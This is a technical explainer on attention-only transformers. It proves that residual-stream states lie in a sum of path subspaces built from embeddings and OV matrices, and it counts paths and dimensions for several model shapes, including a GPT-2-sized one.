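# The residual stream as a constrained subspace in attention-only transformers

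## Attention-only transformers and the residual stream

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position predicts the next token. A standard transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, also called feed-forward networks), which transform the information at each position separately. An attention-only transformer omits the MLPs, leaving embeddings, attention layers and an output layer. Researchers study it mainly because its arithmetic is simple enough to write out in full.

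A transformer keeps a vector of d numbers at every position, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and d is its width. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a small attention-only model with a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of only 32 tokens. The network's structure prevents the residual stream from pointing in most directions of this 2,048-dimensional space, whatever the input text. This raises the questions of which directions remain, whether one can list and label them, and how much of the answer applies to full language models.

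### Embeddings and the running sum

The computation begins with two tables. One holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token embedding, and the other holds a vector for each position in the sequence, the position embedding. The starting state at a position is the sum of the two. If the third token of a text is "cat", the state at position 3 starts as

h_3 = t_cat + p_3

where t_cat comes from the first table and p_3 from the second. The model of Muşat and colleagues has 32 tokens and 32 positions, so every starting state is a sum of two vectors from a stock of 64.

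Some models keep position embeddings out of the residual stream. The models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) add them only when a head computes its attention scores, so the stream starts from the token embedding alone.

Each layer takes the current state as input and adds its output to that state. After any number of layers, the state is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

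A layer's output stays in the residual stream's running sum, but later layers cannot always recover it easily. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that a layer receives only the latest total, so layer 30 has no direct access to what layer 3 wrote. Ordinary numbers have the same problem, since a total of 12 could be 5 + 7 or 4 + 8. Vector contributions, however, remain distinguishable after addition if they point in different directions. How much a later layer can recover depends on this geometry, which is one reason to ask which directions each layer writes in.

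### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer contains one or more heads, which run in parallel. Each head works in a smaller space than the stream, with dimension d_h, called the head width. Elhage and colleagues give 64 and 128 as common values. Most models in their paper have 12 heads of width 64 and a stream of width 768.

Each head has four matrices: query (W_Q), key (W_K), value (W_V) and output (W_O). The first three map a vector of width d down to width d_h, and the last maps a vector of width d_h back up to width d. The head updates the state at position n in four steps.

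1. **Scores.** Multiplying the state at n by W_Q gives a query. Multiplying the state at each position m by W_K gives a key. The score for m is the dot product of query and key. Only position n itself and earlier positions take part, since the model must predict a token without seeing it.
2. **Softmax.** The head exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These attention weights are never negative, and they always sum to one.
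3. **Weighted average.** Multiplying the state at each position m by W_V gives a value vector. The head averages the value vectors using the attention weights.
4. **Write-back.** Multiplying the average by W_O gives a vector of width d, which the layer adds to the state at n.

The four matrices matter only in pairs. The scores depend on W_Q and W_K through a single product, the QK matrix. What the head moves, and how it arrives, depends on W_O and W_V through another product, the OV matrix, written V from here on (so V = W_O W_V, as distinct from the value matrix W_V alone). Averaging the value vectors and then multiplying by W_O gives the same result as averaging the states themselves and then multiplying by V. The update for a whole layer fits on one line:

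h_n ← h_n + Σ_heads V Σ_m A_nm h_m

A_nm is the attention weight from position n to position m. Each head has its own A and V, and the right-hand side uses the states from before the layer. Textbooks often describe the results of all heads as stacked into one long vector and multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the sum above.

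The attention weights A depend on the input, because changing a word changes the queries and keys, while V is a table of numbers that is fixed after training and the same for every text. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model on a text, recording all the attention weights, and then running it again with the weights frozen at those values. In the second run, the output scores for the next token are a linear function of the input tokens. Apart from normalisation steps, which they set aside, everything non-linear inside the model happens in computing A.

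The entries of A are numbers that scale each contribution, sometimes nearly to zero, but cannot change its direction. The directions come from the embeddings and the V matrices, neither of which depends on the text.

### Span, dimension and rank

Every point in a room can be reached by an arrow from one corner. If two arrows lie on the floor but don't lie along the same line, then stretching, shrinking, reversing and adding them can reach any point of the floor, extended indefinitely, but no point above or below it. The set of points that can be reached this way is the span of the two arrows. A span is always a subspace, meaning that adding or rescaling its members always gives another member. Its dimension is the smallest number of arrows needed to reach all of it, so the floor has dimension two. A third arrow that also lies on the floor adds nothing to the span, while one that points even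 slightly upwards extends it to all of three-dimensional space.

The small model's 64 embeddings span at most 64 dimensions. Every starting state lies in this embedding subspace, so at least 1,984 of the 2,048 dimensions are initially unused. This may not be apparent from a state's entries, because the subspace can be tilted relative to the coordinate axes, in which case all 2,048 entries may be nonzero.

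The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the space of its possible outputs. For example, in a stream of width 3 with a head of width 1, W_V might turn a state (x, y, z) into the single number x + 2z, and W_O might turn a number c into the vector (c, c, 0). The state (3, 5, 1) gives the value 5, and the head writes (5, 5, 0). The state (0, 7, −1) gives −2, and the head writes (−2, −2, 0). For any states and attention weights, the output lies on one line through the origin, so the OV matrix has rank one despite its nine entries. The coordinate y has no effect on the output, so the head's width limits what it reads from the stream as well as what it writes.

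In a head of width d_h, the average value vector contains d_h numbers. W_O multiplies each of its d_h columns by one of these numbers and adds the results, so the output lies in the span of those columns, which has at most d_h dimensions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) likewise concludes that each head in a trained language model reads from and writes to a small part of the stream because its matrices have low rank.

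Head width explains only part of why the stream is constrained. The models of Elhage and colleagues have twelve heads of width 64 in each layer, which add up to 768, the width of the stream, so the heads of a single layer could together reach every dimension. Head width imposes no limit in the model of Muşat and colleagues, where each layer's single head is as wide as the stream, at 2,048 dimensions. Its stream is constrained because the model has few embeddings. A matrix cannot produce more dimensions than it receives, so a head that takes in a 64-dimensional subspace writes to at most 64 dimensions, however wide it is.

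### Why researchers remove the MLP layers

All of this depends on V being a fixed matrix. An MLP layer has no equivalent because, between its two matrices, it applies a non-linear function to each number. One simple function of this kind replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to 3 and −2 separately, it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but applied to their sum it gives 1. Because the output for a sum can differ from the sum of the outputs, one cannot follow each embedding through the layer separately.

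Elhage and colleagues call omitting MLPs "a very dramatic simplification" and give two reasons for it. Attention heads posed problems that had not come up in earlier work on vision networks, and studying them alone allowed a cleaner treatment. The team had also had much less success in understanding MLPs, which they describe as a major weakness of the paper. By their count, MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They suspect that less than the remaining third can be understood without MLPs, because many heads interact with MLP layers.

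Removing the MLPs also makes language models worse, though how much worse is disputed. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) measured the loss on held-out text in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error. Deleting the MLPs without changing the number of layers raised the loss by 0.47 nats, so the probability given to the correct next token fell, on a geometric average, by a factor of about 1.6. Part of that increase comes from the model being smaller, but with equal training compute, the standard transformer's loss was still 0.26 nats lower. The study attributes the remaining gap to predictions with little context to draw on, which makes sense if attention's contribution is to retrieve information from the context.

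*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025), by contrast, concludes that MLPs add only marginal gains. It derives an attention-only design from the idea that each layer removes noise from the token vectors, and reports performance comparable to standard transformers on language and vision tasks. The controlled study is a better guide to how much removing MLPs hurts performance, since it matched its models on parameters, depth and computation in turn. *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2025) also suggests that deeper MLPs are useful, since it found that fewer blocks with deeper MLPs reached a lower training loss than the standard arrangement, with fewer parameters in total.

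None of this is a problem for the small models in which the subspace argument first appeared. Muşat and colleagues trained these models on lists of item-label pairs, each followed by one item from the list whose label the model had to supply. They write that MLPs are neither necessary nor useful for this task. Omitting MLPs is sound for studying how attention looks things up, but the results don't show what happens in a model that also has to store facts about the world.

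### Where the argument comes from

The oldest idea used here is to trace separate paths through the attention heads. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) wrote the output of a stack of attention layers as a sum over paths. At each layer, a path goes through one head or, if the network has residual connections, may skip the layer. Each term in the sum combines a product of attention weights that depends on the input with a fixed product of weight matrices. They wanted to show that attention without residual connections or MLPs degenerates rapidly with depth, until every position holds the same vector. The attention-only models discussed here keep their residual connections, which Dong and colleagues found to be crucial in preventing that collapse.

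Elhage and colleagues, who credit Dong and colleagues with the same path structure, developed it into a method for analyzing small trained models. They also described the residual stream as shared by heads that use different subspaces. In an ordinary transformer, however, two heads may write to the same subspace, which makes their contributions hard to tell apart. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoided this by building models that append each head's output as new coordinates instead of adding it to the stream. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, formally defined this design as the disentangled transformer and proved it equivalent to the ordinary attention-only transformer.

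Muşat and colleagues then returned to the ordinary transformer, which adds each layer's output to the residual stream. They observed that a two-layer model with one head per layer uses only four subspaces, each with directions that identify a token or a position. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extended this description to any number of layers and heads in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, which has the same first author, spelled slightly differently. Both papers are chiefly about training, particularly how a model forms an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Each paper presents the claim about subspaces as a preliminary, the first in one short explanatory paragraph and the second in a set of definitions.

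## Why every state is a sum of transformed embeddings

The short proof of this preliminary result shows that the subspace available to a state depends only on the model's weights.

The simplest case is a model with one layer and one head, whose OV matrix is V1. Write x_m for the starting state at position m. After the layer, the state at position n is

h_n = x_n + V1 Σ_m A_nm x_m

Multiplying out the second term gives a weighted sum of vectors of the form V1 t and V1 p, where t is a token embedding and p is a position embedding. Muşat and colleagues' model has 64 such vectors, one for each embedding. They are fixed before the model processes any text, and the text determines only each vector's weight in the sum.

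### Paths and path subspaces

In a deeper model, an embedding can pass through several heads on its way to the final state. A path is a choice of at most one head in each layer. Each chosen head multiplies the embedding by its OV matrix, and in layers where the path has no head, the residual stream carries the embedding forward unchanged.

In a three-layer model, for instance, one path goes through head 4 of layer 1, skips layer 2, and goes through head 7 of layer 3. A token embedding t that takes this path contributes some multiple of V_(3,7) V_(1,4) t to the final state, where the rightmost matrix acts first. Applying the same product to every vector in the embedding subspace gives the path subspace. The path that skips every layer has no matrices, so its path subspace is the embedding subspace.

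The claim also uses sums of subspaces. The sum of two subspaces is the set of all vectors formed by adding a vector from the first to a vector from the second. This set is always a subspace itself.

The claim is that, for any text and after any number of layers, the state at every position lies in the sum of the path subspaces for all paths through those layers.

### The proof by induction

A proof by induction shows that the claim holds before the first layer. It then shows that if the claim holds for the states entering a layer, it also holds for the states leaving it.

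Before the first layer, the only path is the one with no heads. Every starting state lies in the embedding subspace, so the claim holds at this point.

Suppose all the states entering some layer lie in U, the sum of the path subspaces up to that point. A head with OV matrix V acts on them as follows.

1. It averages the states using its attention weights. Because U is a subspace, the average also lies in U.
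2. It multiplies the average by V. Since U is a sum of path subspaces, the result lies in the sum of those path subspaces after V has acted on each. Every one of these is again a path subspace, for the old path with this head added at the end.

The layer then adds its heads' outputs to the old state. The old state lies in U, which accounts for the paths that skip this layer. Every path through the enlarged stack either skips the new layer or goes through exactly one of its heads, so the new states lie in the sum of all the path subspaces, which completes the induction.

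The whole argument fits on one line. If U_ℓ is the subspace that contains every state after layer ℓ, then

U_ℓ = U_(ℓ−1) + Σ_heads V U_(ℓ−1)

Musat and colleagues give this recursion in an appendix and call each head's term its "writing space". They point out that a head's update is a convex combination of earlier states, meaning a weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to one, which the OV matrix then transforms. The result would still lie in the subspace if the weights were negative or did not sum to one. The claim also holds for any OV matrices, so it applies at every stage of training, including random initialisation. Musat and colleagues' theorem about training assumes that different heads write to perpendicular subspaces, but the recursion does not require this.

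The proof requires the embeddings to stay the same across texts. Musat and colleagues also consider rare tokens, which they give new random embeddings in every sequence so that the model cannot memorise them. Because these tokens have no fixed directions, the paper leaves them out of its token subspace and treats them statistically.

### Writing the state out exactly

The induction shows where a state must lie. Substituting each layer's update into the next and multiplying out also gives the state itself:

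h_n = Σ_paths V_path Σ_m (A_path)_nm x_m

V_path is the product of the OV matrices along the path. A_path is the product, in the same order, of the same heads' attention matrices. A head's attention matrix is the table of all its weights A_nm. Elhage and colleagues call multiplying out in this way "path expansion" and apply it to the model's output scores, but the algebra is the same for the states.

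We can send each term through a head separately, even though the head computes its attention weights from the complete state. It computes those weights first, and once they are fixed, the rest of its computation is linear.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas published this decomposition in 2021, in *Attention Is Not All You Need*. They allowed for skipped layers by adding a "head 0" to each layer. Its attention and weight matrices are both the identity, so choosing it leaves everything unchanged. They also observed that A_path is always a matrix of non-negative weights whose rows sum to one, because an average of averages is also an average. The subspace argument relies on the other factor, V_path.

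Since the expansion is a sum, one can measure how much each term contributes to a prediction. Adhikari (2025) did this for a one-layer model with two heads in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. The task is an abstract version of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. At the position where the model answers, the first head's output pointed mostly along the sum of the correct and incorrect name directions. The second head's output pointed mostly along their difference, correct minus incorrect, though it also had some component along the sum. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name. Attention weights are never negative, so the minus sign has to come from the second head's fixed matrix.

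### The four subspaces of a two-layer model

With two layers and one head in each, a path can skip both layers, use only the first head, use only the second, or use both. The expansion therefore has four terms:

h_n = x_n + V1 Σ_m (A1)_nm x_m + V2 Σ_m (A2)_nm x_m + V2V1 Σ_m (A2A1)_nm x_m

Muşat and colleagues list these four subspaces. The first is the span of the embeddings. The second and third contain what each head writes when it retrieves embeddings directly. The fourth contains what the second head writes when it retrieves something the first head wrote. No term contains V1V2, because nothing can pass through the second layer and then go back to the first.

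Each subspace has its own version of every embedding. For a token "cat", these versions are t_cat, V1 t_cat, V2 t_cat and V2V1 t_cat. One state can contain all four, each with a different meaning. For instance, t_cat could mean that the current token is "cat", and V1 t_cat that the previous token was "cat".

### A worked example

An example model has two tokens, A and B, two positions, a stream of width 16, and two layers with one head of width 8 each. The input is the sequence "A B". The four embeddings are t_A, t_B, p_1 and p_2. Each of the four terms is a combination of these embeddings multiplied by that term's matrices, so four coefficients describe each term, in the order (A, B, position 1, position 2). Each group of four coefficients is called a block.

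The starting state is t_A + p_1 = (1, 0, 1, 0) at position 1 and t_B + p_2 = (0, 1, 0, 1) at position 2. The starting state at position 2 gives the first block there, which no later layer changes.

At position 2, head 1 puts weight 0.9 on position 1 and 0.1 on position 2. Its average is

0.9 × (1, 0, 1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1, 0, 1) = (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1)

Multiplying by V1 moves this average into the second subspace, where it keeps the same coefficients. Position 1 also needs updating, because head 2 will attend to it. A head cannot attend to later positions, so at position 1, head 1 puts all its weight on position 1 itself. The second block there is therefore (1, 0, 1, 0).

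Each position now has two blocks. At position 1 they are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), and at position 2 they are (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1). Head 2 puts weight 0.5 on each position and averages both blocks. Averaging the first blocks gives

0.5 × (1, 0, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

and averaging the second blocks gives

0.5 × (1, 0, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) = (0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05)

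Multiplying the first of these averages by V2 gives the third block, and multiplying the second by V2 gives the fourth. The final state at position 2 is the sum of all four blocks.

| Heads on the path | Matrix applied to the embeddings | Coefficients at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Head 1 | V1 | (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) |
| Head 2 | V2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Head 1, then head 2 | V2V1 | (0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05) |

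The product A2A1 gives the fourth block. The rows of A1 are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), and those of A2 are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The second row of the product is (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9, 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1), or (0.95, 0.05). From position 2, head 2 attends equally to the two positions, yet 95 per cent of what it passes on from head 1 originated at position 1. Its attention weights alone are misleading about where that information came from.

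In every block, the two token coefficients match the two position coefficients, but only because each token occurs once. If the input were "A A" and the attention weights stayed the same, the second block would be (1, 0, 0.9, 0.1). A token's coefficient is the total weight on all its occurrences, while each position has its own coefficient. The 16 vectors, four embeddings in four versions each, are the same for both inputs. The coefficients can be recovered from a finished state only if none of these vectors is a linear combination of the others, which depends on how many dimensions the blocks need.

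### V-composition and virtual heads

The fourth block exists because head 2 reads head 1's output through its value matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call V-composition. A later head can also use earlier outputs in its queries or keys, but this changes where it attends and adds no new subspace. They call a V-composed pair a virtual attention head because the fourth term has exactly the form of a single head's output, with attention pattern A2A1 and OV matrix V2V1. If both heads attend to the previous position, the virtual head attends two positions back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attended to the previous position but none that attended two positions back, and they suggest that virtual heads may do this instead.

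A subspace can be available without being of much use. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads, the paths through two attention heads, had only a small effect on the loss of a two-layer model. They ran the model repeatedly on the same text with frozen attention weights. In the first run, they saved each head's output but added nothing to the stream, so the prediction used only the embeddings. In the second, they added the outputs saved in the first, which brought in the paths through a single head. In the third, they added the outputs saved in the second, which brought in the paths through two heads. The change in loss from one run to the next measures the contribution of the longer paths.

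Adhikari's results support the same conclusion. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on the same name task, the second head used the first head's output mainly through its own queries and keys. The model's residual stream has only eight dimensions and its vocabulary has eight tokens, so the embeddings alone can span the whole stream. If they do, the subspace claim rules out no states, although the four-term expansion is still exact.

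The induction head in the model of Muşat and colleagues shows why the fourth block can be unnecessary. The first head attends to the previous position, so the state at each label gains a transformed copy of the item before it. When the query item appears at the end, the second head attends to the label whose copied item matches the query, and multiplies the entire state there by V2. This puts the label in the third block, where the output layer reads it, and the copied item in the fourth. The copied item is the query itself, which is already in the first block, so the fourth block adds no new token information.

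Both results come from small models, so they don't show that virtual heads are unimportant in general. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter much more in larger models. In their example, a head that finds the previous clause would combine with one that finds a subject to produce a virtual head that finds the subject of the previous clause.

### Why few directions do not mean simple functions

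Even with such restricted states, two-layer attention-only models can look up a label in a list they have never seen, which no linear function of the input tokens can do. This is consistent with the proof, which restricts only V_path. The coefficients come from A_path and can depend on the whole context in complicated, non-linear ways.

Even one head makes this visible. Suppose it gives token A a score of 3 and every other token a score of 0. In a context of n tokens of which k are A, the total weight on A is

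k e³ / (k e³ + n − k)

With ten tokens, a single A receives a weight of 0.69. A second A raises their combined weight to only 0.83, so doubling the count does not double the coefficient. Each additional A also lowers the coefficients of all the other tokens, because the weights must sum to one. The heads in the next layer compute their scores from states that already contain these coefficients, then apply another softmax.

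Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory*, separate the two kinds of dependence especially clearly. They study a network of attention layers in which every head computes its scores from the original input. The network has no residual connections, so every path uses one head per layer. With the attention weights held fixed, the output is a sum over paths, and each term is a fixed matrix product times an averaged copy of the input. The network is still highly non-linear in the input, because the weights used for averaging depend on the input. An ordinary transformer can have even more complicated coefficients, because its later scores also depend on the outputs of earlier heads.

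The terms of the expansion are not independent. Removing head 1's contribution from the stream would change the state from which head 2 computes its scores, and therefore the coefficients in the third block. Elhage and colleagues had to freeze the attention patterns in their test to exclude this effect from the measurement.

A head that gives every position the same score shows how much information one fixed subspace can contain. At position n, the head gives weight 1/n to each position up to n, so a token's coefficient is the fraction of the context that it makes up. For "A B A A", the coefficients are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. These coefficients form a histogram of the context, and the head writes every such histogram into the same subspace. With 32 tokens and a context of length 32, there are about 9 × 10¹⁷ possible histograms. If V keeps the token embeddings linearly independent, each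 histogram has its own point in a 32-dimensional subspace.

Trained models use such histograms. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small trained transformers into programs in a variant of RASP, a programming language that mirrors transformer operations. Their translation uses the same induction. Each path has its own program variables, which contain the coefficients of the tokens or positions, and fixed matrices turn these variables back into the residual stream. Their models also contain MLPs, which add further variables, and the translation is exact only if layer normalisation acts linearly. They then removed every part of the program that made little difference, and counted the result as a success if it reproduced the model's predictions on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

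For models trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the remaining program averages the tokens into a histogram and uses it directly as the output scores, so the most frequent character gets the highest score. A one-layer and a four-layer model were both reduced to equivalent three-line programs, although the full translation of the four-layer model had more than 16 million lines.

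Another model learned to recognise which symbols may come next in a string of nested brackets with a depth of at most four. Here too, a uniform average produces a histogram of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins the string. An opening bracket is allowed only if fewer than four brackets are unclosed. The histogram contains fractions instead of counts, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its fraction corresponds to a count of one. The model therefore allows an opening bracket when the fraction of opening brackets minus that of closing brackets is less than four times the fraction of start markers. An MLP performs this comparison, so the proof for attention-only models covers only the histogram.

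Because of the restriction on directions, an attention layer cannot create a new direction for "cream" preceded by "ice". If one head copies the previous token, the state at "cream" contains t_cream + V1 t_ice, and a later head has to detect the combination from these two parts. An MLP can respond to the pair and write a separate vector for it. Huang and colleagues found both approaches in models trained to copy strings in which no pair of adjacent symbols repeats. One extracted program uses an MLP to build a variable with a coordinate for every possible sequence of three symbols, which would take 17,576 coordinates for an alphabet of 26 letters. Another program for the same task uses only attention operations.

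## Counting the subspaces and the dimensions they need

A stream of width d has at most d independent directions. The number of paths and the number of dimensions their subspaces can occupy together therefore determine whether every path can have its own subspace and whether any part of the stream must stay unused.

### The number of paths

In a model with L layers of H heads, a path has 1 + H options in each layer, since it can also skip the layer. The number of paths is therefore

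(1 + H)^L

Musat and colleagues give the same count. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas break it down by path length in *Attention Is Not All You Need*. A path through exactly k heads uses one head in each of k layers. There are C(L, k) ways to choose k layers from L and H^k ways to choose the heads, which gives C(L, k) · H^k paths. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has one path through no heads, 24 through one and 144 through two, for a total of 169. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of heads grows linearly with the number of layers, while the number of two-head combinations grows quadratically and the number of three-head combinations cubically.

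In deep models, nearly all paths are long. With 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 paths go through a single head and 9,504 go through two, but 77 per cent of all paths go through eleven or twelve. Long paths may matter much less than you would expect from their number. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas infer from their collapse theorem that networks with residual connections rely heavily on short paths and behave like ensembles of shallow networks. The theorem covers networks without residual connections, so they are extrapolating, though they report experiments that support the inference.

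### The number of dimensions

Let r_ℓ be an upper bound on the dimension of U_ℓ, the subspace that contains every state after layer ℓ. Before the first layer, this is D_0, the dimension of the embedding subspace. Each head in layer ℓ then adds the subspace V U_(ℓ−1), which has no more dimensions than U_(ℓ−1) and no more than d_h, the largest possible rank of V. The H heads together add at most H times the smaller of these two numbers, and the total cannot exceed the width of the stream:

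r_0 = D_0

r_ℓ = min(d, r_(ℓ−1) + H · min(d_h, r_(ℓ−1)))

As long as the incoming subspace has at most d_h dimensions, where d_h is the head width, each layer multiplies the bound by 1 + H. The number of paths grows by the same factor, so every path can have its own full copy of the embedding subspace. Once the incoming subspace has more than d_h dimensions, each layer adds only H · d_h dimensions to the bound, which then grows linearly with depth.

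The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A head in layer ℓ is the last step of (1 + H)^(ℓ−1) paths, one for each route through the earlier layers, and all of them must share the head's d_h output dimensions.

The earlier worked example, with four embeddings, a stream of width 16 and one head of width 8 in each of two layers, only just avoids this problem. Its bound goes from 4 to 8 to 16, so for typical weights the sixteen labelled vectors are independent, and one can recover all sixteen coefficients from the final state. With heads of width 4, the bound would go from 4 to 8 to 12. Head 2 would have to write the third and fourth blocks, which have eight coefficients in total, into the same four dimensions, so many different sets of coefficients would produce the same output.

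Keeping all the path subspaces separate requires a width of at least D_0 · (1 + H)^L. The training theorem of Musat and colleagues in effect requires this width, because it assumes that each head copies its whole input space, without distortion, into a subspace perpendicular to the incoming stream and to the other heads' outputs. They justify the assumption by noting that large random projections write into nearly perpendicular subspaces. Tiberi and colleagues describe a similar expansion in their network without residual connections, where the attention paths map an N_0-dimensional input to a space of N_0 · H^L dimensions, with one copy for each path. An ordinary stream would have to fit all these copies into d dimensions.

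### One wide head per layer

The model of Muşat and colleagues has plenty of room. With 32 tokens and 32 positions, D_0 is at most 64, and the head width never restricts anything, because each layer's single head is as wide as the stream. The bound doubles with each layer:

- 64 dimensions before the first layer
- 128 after the first layer
- 256 after the second layer

At least 1,792 of the 2,048 dimensions stay unused for any input. With more layers of the same kind, the upper bound on the number of dimensions used would keep doubling and reach 2,048 after the fifth layer. The model therefore has unused dimensions partly because it is shallow, not only because it is very wide.

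The reachable states span slightly fewer than 256 dimensions because their coefficients are constrained. Every starting state contains exactly one token and one position, each with a coefficient of one. Attention weights sum to one, so averaging preserves these totals. In each of the four blocks, the 32 token coefficients therefore sum to one, as do the 32 position coefficients. The equality of these eight sums gives seven independent linear equations, which also hold for every linear combination of reachable states. The reachable states therefore span at most 256 − 7 = 249 dimensions. This bound is a new calculation from the architecture. Muşat and colleagues give 64 dimensions for each subspace, which is correct for the span of the transformed embeddings, but the reachable states do not fill that span.

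The same calculation gives 63 dimensions before the first layer and 125 after it. The eight sums are equal and each is fixed at one, so the states lie in an affine subspace (a subspace shifted away from the origin) of at most 248 dimensions. Each 17-token sequence starts at a random place in the 32 positions, so the query item, where the model makes its prediction, can occupy only positions 17 to 32. The other 16 positions never appear in the query's first block, so its states span at most 233 dimensions.

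The missing dimensions reveal an ambiguity in the labels. Adding the same vector c to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves each starting state unchanged, because the state contains one of each. Later states are also unchanged, because the coefficients still sum to one in every block. The model's states therefore determine the direction for "cat" only up to a shift shared by every token. The shift cancels in differences such as t_cat − t_dog. If the token embeddings sum to zero, as Musat and colleagues assume in their theory, the ambiguity disappears, because any shift would change the sum.

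### Twelve narrow heads

The next two models are also calculations from the recursion, not published analyses. The first keeps the 64 embedding dimensions but has a stream of width 768 and 12 heads of width 64 in each layer. Each head can write 64 dimensions, so after one layer the bound is

min(768, 64 + 12 × 64) = min(768, 832) = 768

The bound now equals the width of the stream, so it no longer rules anything out. Eleven heads would have been enough to reach that width, since 64 + 11 × 64 = 768. Requiring attention weights to sum to one doesn't lower the bound. There are 13 blocks with two sums each, so 25 equations reduce 832 to 807, which is still more than 768.

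This is mainly due to the number of heads, not the narrower stream. If the 2,048-wide model had 32 heads of width 64 per layer, its bound after one layer would be the smaller of 2,048 and 64 + 2,048, so it too would rule out nothing. The OV matrices of the 32 heads would contain no more parameters in total than that of the single wide head, but 32 different matrices would act on the embeddings, and each could map them into a new subspace.

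Most transformers have this problem because of how their dimensions are chosen. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the usual rule, that the head width equals the stream width divided by the number of heads. Its example is BERT base, a language model with a width of 768 and 12 heads of width 64. Under this rule, H · d_h = d, so the bound reaches the full width at the first layer whose incoming subspace has at least d_h dimensions. The wide single-head model follows the same rule, but its subspace starts with at most 64 dimensions from the embedding, far fewer than its head width of 2,048.

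The states may not fill the stream even when the bound allows it. If all twelve heads had the same attention weights, they would act like a single head whose OV matrix is the sum of their twelve OV matrices, and the states after one layer would span at most 128 dimensions. Heads may also write to overlapping subspaces, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports weak evidence that heads in a trained model overlap more in what they write than in what they read. The architecture alone doesn't determine how much of the stream the states use in a model of this shape, so one has to measure it.

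### The shape of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, 12 heads of width 64 per layer and a stream of width 768. An attention-only model of this shape has 13^12 paths, or about 2.3 × 10^13. Its 144 heads have 9,216 output dimensions in total, but the stream has only 768. About 1.8 × 10^12 paths end at each head in the last layer, and they all share its 64 output dimensions.

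The claim that every state lies in the embedding subspace rules out nothing here, even before the first layer. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and only 768 of them need linearly independent embeddings for that subspace to be the whole stream.

The table compares the three models, with two layers in the second. The last row gives D_0 · (1 + H)^L, the width that would keep every path subspace separate.

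| | Muşat and colleagues | Twelve narrow heads | Shape of GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the stream | 2,048 | 768 | 768 |
| Layers | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Heads per layer | 1 of width 2,048 | 12 of width 64 | 12 of width 64 |
| Embedding dimensions, at most | 64 | 64 | 768 |
| Paths | 4 | 169 | 2.3 × 10^13 |
| Bound after the first layer | 128 | 768 | 768 |
| Width for separate subspaces | 256 | 10,816 | 1.8 × 10^16 |

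The proof and the expansion of each state into a sum over paths hold in all three models, and anyone who knows the weights and attention patterns can calculate any single term. In the second and third models, however, a finished state does not determine a unique set of coefficients, because there are far more coefficients than the 768 numbers in the state.

### What happens when the subspaces do not fit

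Information can get lost or mixed up inside a head or in the stream itself. A head of width 64 that reads a 768-dimensional stream passes on only 64 numbers from each position, so W_V discards at least 704 dimensions before the head writes anything. In the stream, different heads may write in overlapping directions.

In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, at angles of 120 degrees to each other, can represent three features. Each feature is either present or absent, and the state is the sum of the vectors for the features present. The test for a feature is the dot product of the state with its vector. With only the first feature present, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With the first two present, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. In both cases, only the features present give positive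 results. With all three present, the vectors sum to zero, so the state is the same as when no features are present.

Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. It also works better in high dimensions, where there are many nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about 1/√768, or 0.036. Ten other features, each with strength one and a random direction, add a typical error of about √(10/768), or 0.11, to a feature whose true value is one. A hundred other features give an error of 0.36, and 768 give an error as large as the signal.

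Attention heads do not always keep the number of active features small. A head that attends to one position copies one token, but a head that averages over the whole context writes a histogram in which hundreds of tokens may have small coefficients. *Attention as Binding* (2025) compares transformers to vector-symbolic architectures, which store several items in one vector by adding them together. In its account, the outputs of many heads accumulate in a residual stream of fixed size and interfere with one another because learned embeddings and key projections are not perfectly perpendicular. Attention spread over many positions blurs the stored items further.

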